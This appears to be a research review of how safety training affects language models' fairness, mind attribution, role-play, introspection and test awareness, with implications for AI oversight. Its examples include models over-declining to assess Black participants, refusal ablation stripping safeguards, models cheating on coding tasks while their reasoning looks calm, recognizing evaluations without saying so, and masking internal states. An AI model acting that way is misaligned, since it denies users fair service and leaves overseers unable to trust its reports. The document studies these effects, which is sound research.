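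The model first states how likely the participant is to report truthfully. An answer of ½ makes the report uninformative, because a false report would be as likely as a true one. Arnold and colleagues call this answer declining to assess the participant. They varied only the participant's description, using 22 descriptions and ten model configurations in 6,600 sessions.

In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess a Black participant 46% of the time and a white one 9% of the time. When it did assess them, it trusted the Black participant slightly more. An audit that looked only at those sessions would therefore find no harm to Black participants. Let π be the share of sessions in which the model declines, and *d* the average reliability it states in the others. Declining then lowers the participant's overall reliability by

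π(*d* − ½)

If *d* were 0.7 for both participants, the loss would be 0.092 for the Black participant and 0.018 for the white one.

The reaction depended on particular words more than on the groups they name. Models cited race for "Black" and for the Spanish "afrodescendiente," but not for "negro," the ordinary Spanish word for Black. They cited a protected identity for the Spanish "indígena" but never for the English "Indigenous." Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they declined. Telling them to treat the descriptions as irrelevant made them decline most participants, including those without a description.

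The models could still judge reliability from a participant's record. In a twelve-round version, they learned after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, their trust in Black and white participants with identical records differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. The single-round failures therefore look like a learned response to certain words, and the underlying ability seems intact. Arnold and colleagues attribute the response to alignment training, but they didn't test versions of the models without it. Their attribution relies mainly on how the models justified their answers, for example by stating that they had not used the participant's race.

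### Minds in machines, animals and the model itself

Developers also train assistants not to claim feelings or consciousness. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues asked whether this training weakens a model's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In one test, a shopper puts a can of soup in her basket without knowing that it contains broken glass, and the model has to predict what she will do next. The researchers separately measured how readily the model attributes a mind to something, with questions such as how far a cheetah experiences emotions.

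The study covered post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and used refusal ablation to estimate how the models would behave without safety training. The ablation clearly disabled refusals, raising the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 2–3% to 82–83%, according to a safety classifier.

The models then rated different things from 0 to 10, answering each question 100 times. The table shows the average increase after refusal ablation in this study, then the averages from a July follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the average for 500 people in the United States.

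| What the model rated | Increase, March study | Before ablation, follow-up | After ablation, follow-up | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.07 | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.28 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 2.13 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Oceans, trees and the like | 2.32 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 1.62 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 0.74 | 7.00 | 7.57 | not asked |

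The increases are statistically significant except for humans, where the March result was borderline. Before ablation, the models rated chatbots, technology and natural objects about the same as people did, and rated only animals clearly below the human average. If safety training caused this gap, a rule meant for statements about AI has also lowered the models' estimates of animal minds. That could affect their answers to serious questions, such as whether fish suffer.

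However, refusal ablation did not make the models better at telling likely minds from unlikely ones. People rated animals 4.39 points above technology, while the models' gap was 2.16 points before ablation and 1.93 after. Most ratings rose together, which resembles a lower threshold for attributing minds.

The models also became more willing to affirm other doubtful claims. In the follow-up, their average belief in vampires rose from 0.84 to 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 3. Ablation may make models more likely to say yes in general, although the small change for humans suggests this isn't the whole effect. Asking the models to rate uncontroversial properties, such as a robot's durability, before and after ablation would help separate this general tendency from the rest of the effect.

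The averages also hide large differences between the models. In the follow-up, Gemma 2 2B's rating of its own consciousness rose from 1.88 to 7.56, while Gemma 2 9B's rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. The March study found an increase of 1.97 points in the 9B model when it reasoned before answering, but only 0.22 when it answered immediately. How much safety training suppresses such claims therefore depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering.

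### Whether theory of mind survives

If the refusal direction were holding back theory of mind, removing it should raise the scores. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in either study:

| Test | March study, change (standard error) | Follow-up, change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, stories about several people | +2.4 (3.7) | −1.4 (−6.0 to 3.2) |
| HI-ToM, nested beliefs about hidden objects | −4.2 (2.5) | +0.2 (−1.8 to 2.1) |
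| SimpleToM, predictions such as the soup question | +0.8 (1.6) | not reported |

The entries are percentage points of accuracy. The March study can't rule out changes of several points, since the range within two standard errors of the first result is about −5 to 10. The follow-up is more precise, particularly for HI-ToM, and makes a large effect of the refusal direction unlikely.

Another result from the follow-up complicates this separation. The researchers found a direction that distinguishes claims of consciousness from denials and added it to the models' activations. This raised the ratings even more than refusal ablation did, but it also lowered HI-ToM accuracy by 6.8 points (3.5 to 10.1). Kim and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that suppressing claims of consciousness did worsen theory of mind in the models they examined at the start of the project, and that this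 changed with new releases. If they are right, newer training produced the separation, and developers can't assume it will hold for every model.

### How the directions moved

Kim and colleagues also compared directions in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B. They derived a refusal direction from prewritten refusals and compliant answers, and a mind-attribution direction from prewritten statements that affirmed or denied a mind. In the last layer, the angle between the two directions widened from 97° in the base model to 122° after post-training. In the follow-up, which averaged over all layers, the angle widened less, from 100° to 110°.

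The average cosine between the refusal direction and the direction for affirming a mind went from about −0.17 in the base model to −0.34. Moving the activations one unit toward refusal therefore moves them about a third of a unit away from affirming a mind, twice as far as before. The average angle between refusal and theory of mind stayed at 86°. As a control, the researchers paired the same subjects with physical properties, such as a cheetah's speed. The direction for physical properties did not shift significantly, so the mention of robots or animals alone doesn't explain the result.

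### Limits of refusal ablation as a comparison

Refusal ablation is a convenient but imperfect substitute for a model without safety training. It removes a single direction from a finished assistant and leaves everything else that post-training changed. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's judgment that a request is harmful lies partly along a different direction. If safety training damaged theory of mind through changes elsewhere in the weights, ablation wouldn't repair the damage, and the scores would stay the same, as they did here. Ablation could also remove something the model learned in pretraining.

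Ablation also doesn't reveal which training examples caused the effect. Kim and colleagues checked the 260 harmful requests they had used to derive the refusal direction. About 89% concerned malicious use, such as cyberattacks, and nearly all got the lowest score for treating an AI as having a mind. They conclude that training against misuse unintentionally suppresses mind attribution. But these requests were the researchers' own prompts, not the developers' training data. The developers may have trained the models directly to deny feelings, in sentences that resemble refusals. Settling the question would require post-training the same base model twice, with and without examples about AI minds, and comparing the two versions' ratings of animals.

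### Playing villains

Portraying a bad character requires a model to write things it would avoid when speaking as an assistant. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (November 2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. Other language models then rated the performance and deducted points for anything out of character:

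*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

*D* is the sum of the deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest single one, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. Two deductions of 2 points each in a scene with four turns give 5 − 2 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.4.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop in scores occurs between flawed people and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than malice. Changing the prompt between first and third person made little difference. Having the model reason first didn't help either, as villains scored 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

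Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties, compared with 3.33 for cruelty. Yi and colleagues point out that the most penalized traits are those that conflict most directly with training for honesty and helpfulness. Their data fit this explanation only partly. Villains described as loyal had a higher average penalty (3.74) than deceitful ones, though only 23 villains were described as loyal. One of the easiest villains, Lilith in *City of Glass*, is malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, much like the hardest.

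In one scene that illustrates the typical failure, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, had her probe for weaknesses with smiles and hints. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted the king and gave away a secret.

### Unwilling or unable

Models may write villains poorly because safety training makes them unwilling to, or because they don't know how. Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, but they didn't test base models or versions with less safety training. Villains may also be hard to write, because a manipulator's words have to differ from the manipulator's aims. Only 2.6% of the characters in the researchers' full collection are villains. If villains are equally rare in pretraining data, models have fewer good examples to learn from.

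Comparing models doesn't settle whether safety training makes them worse at playing villains. Yi and colleagues note that the Claude models, known for strong safety training, rank low in villain roles. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower playing villains than playing moral paragons. But Grok 4 Fast's score fell by nearly as much, 0.72 points, and Kumar and colleagues found that its successor rarely refuses anything.

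Claude turned the scene into an openly hostile shouting match, whereas a model that avoided all unpleasantness would have softened it. This fits Yi and colleagues' suggestion that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. It is also consistent with Claude being unable to keep a character's motive hidden over several turns.

There is better evidence that at least some models can tell whether a villain is played well or badly. The raters were language models, and they made specific criticisms, noting that the queen had revealed vital information too readily and that her rage didn't suit someone so controlled. However, the study has no human ratings for comparison, and if safety training distorts a model's idea of a villain, it may distort the ratings too.

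Two additional tests would make the cause clearer. Researchers could ask each model to rank its own scene against one with a better, subtler villain, without telling it who wrote either. A model that prefers the subtler scene can recognize a better villain than it writes. Researchers could also apply refusal ablation to an open model and see whether its villains improve. Improvement would suggest that training was suppressing a skill the model had, but a lack of improvement would not rule out either explanation.

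### Why suppression spreads

Overlapping directions are one likely cause of this spread. If training pushes a model toward refusal, concepts whose directions overlap with refusal will move too, as the angles for mind attribution suggest. This overlap can change answers without destroying much information. With a cosine of −0.34 between the two directions, removing the refusal direction leaves 88% (1 − 0.34²) of the squared length of the mind-attribution direction. Overlap might also explain why, in earlier work cited by *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), reducing gender or racial bias sometimes worsened untargeted disparities.

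A stronger possibility is that a model uses the same features to warn about a behavior and to perform it. Suppressing the behavior would then directly weaken the ability to warn about it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports evidence for such sharing, though its experiment taught a behavior instead of suppressing it. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on programming examples that presented security flaws in different ways, then had it write code for tasks where such flaws could occur, such as database queries.

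| Fine-tuning examples | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with a warning not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, for example in fiction | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warnings gave essentially no protection because the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is not statistically significant. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 answers per condition. At that size, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −14 to 27 percentage points, so the warnings could have helped considerably.

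Every answer from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning. The model had therefore learned to associate the warning with the insecure code. Conditional training, the labeling method that Korbak and colleagues favored, relies on the same kind of association but blocks the "bad" marker when the model generates text. Blocking the warning might have reduced the insecure code here, but Enkhbayar didn't report trying it.

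Enkhbayar then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the internal features of another model, Gemma 2 2B. One feature, associated with code execution, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. A linear probe trained on insecure code without warnings also detected insecure code with warnings. Enkhbayar infers that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from implementing it.

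The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Both kinds of text contained the insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code would be active in both. Other features could still distinguish a warning from a recommendation, but the probe wasn't trained to detect that difference. A better comparison would use warnings that explain the flaw without including any code.

The link between these features and the behavior is uncertain too. Setting four related features to zero while the model wrote left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the identified features held at zero lowered that rate to 0%. This shows that further training can remove the behavior, but it doesn't show that warning depends on the same features.

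This is weak evidence that suppressing a behavior damages a model's ability to warn about it. It comes from one author's experiments on code, in models of at most 3 billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured recognition after suppressing a behavior. A direct test would train a model to stop writing insecure code, then ask it to find and explain the same flaws in code written by someone else.

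## What a model can report about itself after training

Researchers can check a model's answer when they ask it to find a flaw in someone else's code, but they usually can't when they ask about its own internal state. To test those reports fairly, they need to know the state already, and the simplest way to do that is to create it themselves.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a procedure called concept injection. To find a direction for a word such as "bread," Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this direction, *v*, to the activations *h* at one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

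*h* → *h* + α*v*

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and only then named the right concept. The order matters because injecting the direction for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread" even if it hasn't detected the injection. A model that has just written an out-of-place "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. To report the injection before naming the concept, the model has to rely on its activations.

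Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested but well behind current ones, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they weren't just pushing it toward yes. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean," and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The result also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

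Lindsey also tested variants of these models that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. If ordinary safety training hides the ability to detect injected concepts, these variants should do better, but the results were mixed. Some older released models were reluctant to take part, and their variants did better. The variants of Claude Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reported injected concepts significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Other variants often claimed to detect a thought when there was none. The base models also raised many false alarms, and none did better than chance, so some form of post-training seems necessary for the ability.

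### Removing the refusal direction

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, examined the role of refusals more directly, using 500 concepts and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. Ablating refusal raised the share of injections the model detected from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share in which it also named the concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0.0% to 7.3%.

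d′ doesn't confirm the large gain in sensitivity that these figures seem to show. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so researchers usually replace it with half a false alarm, which is a rate of 0.5% with 100 control trials and 0.1% with 500.

| | Detections | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation, zero counted as 0.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Before ablation, zero counted as 0.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 1.85 | 2.16 |
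| After ablation | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

Depending on the correction, sensitivity either rose by about half a unit or stayed the same. The criterion fell sharply under both corrections, so the model certainly became more biased toward answering yes. This fits the earlier finding that refusal ablation makes models attribute more of a mind to almost everything.

A real gain in sensitivity is still plausible, because the simple formula assumes that the evidence varies equally on trials with and without an injection. At a stronger injection, Gemma's detection rates ranged from 0% for some concepts to 100% for others, so the evidence probably varies more when there is an injection. If the slope is 0.6 instead of 1, which is in the range Cacioli found for factual questions, an ablated model strict enough to raise false alarms only 0.1% of the time would still detect about 26% of injections.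 The original model detected 10.8%, so on this assumption ablation improved sensitivity.

Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment in four other models, estimating detection from the difference between each model's scores for "Yes" and "No." At the best setting for each model, ablation widened the gap between detections and false alarms by 14.6 percentage points in OLMo 3.1 32B and 58.2 in Gemma, and the other three models fell in between. Removing a random direction of the same size generally produced no gain. Computing an AUC from the same score differences would show how much of the improvement comes from greater sensitivity.

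Their best evidence that trained denials hide the ability comes from fine-tuning the five models with direct preference optimization on about 1,000 pairs of answers about internal states. In one set of pairs, the preferred answer affirmed having such states and the rejected one denied it. In another, the preferred answer claimed only something that plays the same role as a human feeling. At the injection strength used in the ablation experiment, training on the more modest claim improved detection in all five models, and training on the bolder claim improved it in four. False alarms stayed near zero in both cases. Training on emotional language also increased detections, but it greatly increased false alarms too. Training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to come from reversing the denial rather than from a more expressive style.

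Macar and colleagues got a larger improvement from a much smaller change. They trained a single vector, added to Gemma's activations on every prompt, to produce correct reports for 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed that a model already has a skill if a very short addition brings it out. By that standard, Gemma already had most of this skill. Part of it could be new, since the vector was trained on correct answers. But injection worked best at much the same layers as before, which suggests that the vector mainly amplified an existing mechanism.

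### The training that creates the ability

Gemma's base version couldn't distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. It claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. This is evidence against the view that post-training only suppresses the ability, because base models should then have more of it.

OLMo 3.1 32B's developers released a version from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the ability appears. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both raised many false alarms. False alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, while some true detections remained. Macar and colleagues then repeated the preference stage with 5,000 pairs, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

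| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official version after preference training | +9.8 |
| New preference training | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
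| Preference training without safety examples | +11.5 |
| Preference training on safety examples alone | +3.8 |

The negative values may partly reflect the scoring. Strong injections make some answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer counted as a failure to detect.

The model needed to compare better answers with worse ones, since training on the better answers alone did not help. The subject of the examples hardly mattered: leaving out safety examples reduced the effect only slightly, and preference training on mathematics alone gave +7.8. It is unclear why learning to prefer some answers about mathematics should help a model notice a change in its own activations.

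The researchers traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "No." These gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and an injected concept makes them less active through many weak features in earlier layers. When the researchers restored the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This pattern is much weaker in the base model but remains after refusal ablation.

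Preference training thus seems to teach the model to answer "No" by default, which prevents false alarms, and to override that default when something is unusual. The denials it learns along with refusal make the override harder to trigger. Post-training can therefore improve self-report relative to the base model even though refusal suppresses some of it, as the ablation results show.

These results concern injected words such as "bread" and "justice," which nobody had trained the models to avoid. To study suppression, researchers could inject the direction for flattery into a model before and after training it against flattery, with a neutral concept as a control. If the model's reports of flattery declined but its reports of the neutral concept did not, the training would have affected its awareness of flattery in particular.

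### A signal that fades before the answer

A model can also contain evidence of an injection that it almost always denies. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces in its stored activations. The injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%.

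They then applied the model's final word-scoring step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers. A difference between trials with and without an injection emerged around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

With a suitable prompt, the model's answers reflected more of the signal. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. But the same text lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen, accuracy was highest when the prompt combined meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient.

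Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the fading but test none. Post-training may be the cause, if human raters penalized claims of unusual abilities or safety training discouraged claims of self-awareness. Pretraining could also be the cause, because few texts describe an AI that can examine its own states. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no." Macar and colleagues' results favor post-training, but they come from other models and a different procedure. Running Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' procedure on the base version of Qwen would test the post-training explanation directly, because any fading in that model can't be due to post-training.

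The signal may also not mean that the model notices anything. Injection hardly affected questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers about the injection did. The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, with 99.9% accuracy for "programming," though it never picked "cats" or "bread." Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effect of an injection persists, not that the model recognizes it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text of the prompt. The models may therefore detect that something is odd without representing it as a fact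 about themselves.

### Representations that a model can put into words

A model could also fail to report something because the information is in the wrong form. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a small set of representations on which reports seem to depend, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model likelier to use a particular word at some point, whether or not it is about to do so. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* affects the final layer's activations, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

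*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Apart from a rescaling step, a word's score is *u* · *Jh*, where *u* is the vector the model uses to score that word at its last layer. The highest-scoring words give a rough list of what the model is ready to talk about. Usually at most about 25 word directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

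The researchers tested whether reports depend on this small part by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's direction into the part made of word directions, which held 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. When they used the small part to swap the model's chosen item for another, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A swap of equal size using the remainder had this result in 5% of trials. It had no effect when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the small part in later layers.

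A model can use information that is outside this part. When Claude was given a passage about past events, it continued in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared on the list only when the prompt asked when the events took place. A probe might find such information in the activations, and the model might act on it but not mention it when spontaneously describing itself.

Post-training adds to the words a model is ready to produce. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that all the pain is gone. Partway through that sentence, the words the post-trained model was ready to produce included "unsafe," "dangerous" and "WARNING," while the base model's included "pain," "now" and "feels." The post-trained model had begun to assess the danger before the sentence ended. This is consistent with the evidence that refusal training sharpens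 the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Some of the additions never appear in the answer. The researchers found questions that have no agreed answer but on which Claude had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. They then wrote the start of Claude's answer, choosing the option it liked less. "BUT" rose far more on the post-trained model's list than on the base model's. Yet the post-trained model argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases, and it almost never objected. When the opening was instead a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, the model argued for the error only 3% of the time. So the model can object to a wrong opening, but on the questions about its own preferences it represented a conflict without mentioning it.

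The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then received safety training. Before the safety training, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent on its list as it began to answer ordinary coding requests. The safety training only partly reduced these words, but it also only partly removed the misbehavior, which persisted in coding. The remaining words therefore don't show that the training merely hid the misbehavior.

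The lists are limited evidence because they contain only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, and they don't show how those concepts relate. "BUT" could mark a conflict between two statements rather than the model's judgment about itself, although the controls make this less likely.

### Descriptions of learned behavior

Developers often want to know how a model tends to behave, which they can't learn from a report on its current activations. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can sometimes describe behaviors they were trained to perform but not to describe. For instance, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, though no example described the behavior.

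Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such descriptions change when developers train the behavior away. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure code samples. Both kinds of data are known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful on many other subjects. They then realigned the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

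At each stage, they gave the models 320 provocative prompts and kept the most harmful of ten answers to each. They also had the models rate themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, the scores were close to zero.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, misaligned | Harmfulness, realigned | Self-rating, misaligned | Self-rating, realigned |
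|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, self-ratings rose and fell with the behavior (rank correlation 0.79). Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it.

In the trivia models, however, realignment removed most of the self-rated harm but well under half of the measured harm. The largest model returned almost to normal, from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller two again described themselves as mostly harmless while still giving harmful answers. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the worst of ten answers measures what a model is capable of, while a self-rating may describe its typical behavior. But if the gap is real, realignment corrected the models' self-descriptions more than their behavior, and a developer who relied on those self-descriptions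 would stop realigning too early.

The changed reports may also be accurate without the models having any access to their own dispositions. A model trained on wrong trivia answers may have learned to give wrong answers in general. When asked whether it is honest, it would then reverse its usual answer and say "dishonest," which happens to be true. The insecure-code models are a useful check because their training examples contained no false statements about the world. Their self-ratings rose less, but still clearly. However, these models may have adopted the role of a villain and called themselves harmful because villains in stories do. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have shaped the self-descriptions directly, without any introspection.

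Questions with known answers would help to separate these explanations. A model that only reverses its answers should also deny being a language model, and one playing a villain should claim crimes it has no tendency to commit. A stricter test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model trained on records of that behavior. Models did so in work by Binder and colleagues. If a realigned model can still do this for its remaining harmful answers, its reports draw on more than a trained description.

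### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Models often represent this, but their output seldom mentions it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this representation in six open models from four families. They derived a direction in the models' activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation. At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

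The researchers collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from the honesty test to see how often the models mentioned being tested. Another language model scored every answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and almost all the rest scored 1, a weak or ambiguous sign. When a question looked more test-like in the model's internal activity, the answer was hardly more likely to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of any model, about what random directions produced. But adding the direction for evaluation while the models wrote made them mention tests more, by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B.

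Three features of the experiment could help explain the weak correlation. All 1,000 questions came from a test, so the direction had to rank test questions by how test-like they were, which is harder than separating them from conversations. Nearly every answer scored 0, which left little variation to predict. The direction also may not represent evaluation alone, since the test questions and the real conversations differed in topic, style and length.

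Nobody asked these models whether they thought they were being tested, so their failure to mention a test isn't a denial. Most people taking an exam don't remark on it either. There is also no sign that post-training made Olmo 3 32B less likely to express awareness of tests. The share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. The direction also separated tests from conversations better after fine-tuning. Other models mention tests much more often. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because it so often stated that it was being tested.

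Researchers could ask each version of the model directly whether it is being tested, in a mix of tests and real conversations, and count its hits and false alarms. They could then compare the model's sensitivity with the probe's and see whether any stage of training widened the gap.

### Whether suppressing expression teaches concealment

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. Anthropic regards this masking as a form of learned deception that could spread to other situations, and would prefer models that express such states openly. "Emotion" here refers to measurable patterns in the model's activations and does not imply that the model feels anything.

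The research behind this argument shows that such patterns exist and affect behavior. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "afraid" direction became more active as a user's reported dose of Tylenol rose to dangerous levels, though only a number in the prompt changed.

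In a related experiment, researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating and added the direction for "desperate" to its activations. Claude cheated more often, and in some cases its reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Reducing the direction for "calm" also increased cheating, but with visible outbursts in the text. A representation can therefore influence a model's behavior without showing in what it writes.

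But the researchers created this hidden desperation by changing the activations, not by training the model to stop expressing emotion, so the experiment shows that masking is possible but not that such training causes it. No experiment here tests the further claim that masking would spread into wider deception. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model's activations, which complicates the idea of a hidden one. The directions mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's.

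Anthropic reports that post-training also made the directions for "broody," "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. If training had only taught the model to hide its emotions, these directions would have stayed as active as before.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides further evidence that training on words can change internal states. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had invented a software bug. After training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent among those it was ready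 to use. Removing the internal directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

Training the model to state a principle thus made the principle active even when nobody asked about it. Training it never to mention desperation could similarly weaken its representation of desperation, or it could leave the representation intact and only keep it out of the answer, as the masking argument assumes. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model to remove emotional language from its answers and another to make an equally large change of style. They could then compare how active the emotion directions are in the two copies, whether each reports pressure when asked, and how honest each is about unrelated matters.

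## Consequences for human oversight of AI systems

Developers use language models to screen requests, grade other models' answers and look for faults, because people can't read everything these systems write. If training away bad behavior weakens a model's understanding of it, these checks could weaken too, by an amount that depends on the task.

### What each task requires

| Oversight task | Ability it needs | Suppression most likely to harm it |
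|---|---|---|
| Reviewing another model's answers | Recognizing the behavior and explaining the verdict | Preference training that changes the readout; unlearning, for technical subjects |
| Moderating content | Recognition with a steady criterion, across dialects and contexts | Filtering; refusal training |
| Writing test cases | Portraying the behavior convincingly | Refusal training, if the model declines; filtering or unlearning, if it no longer knows how |
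| Disclosing its own faults | Self-report | Preference training that rewards denials |
| Supplying activations for probes | An internal representation | Concept erasure; unlearning that scrambles activations |

Some of these problems already occur, though their cause is often unclear. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, reports that when language models were used as judges, up to 70% of their judgments of unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. The figure combines refusals with other failures, so it is weak evidence of whether the models could have judged the prompts.

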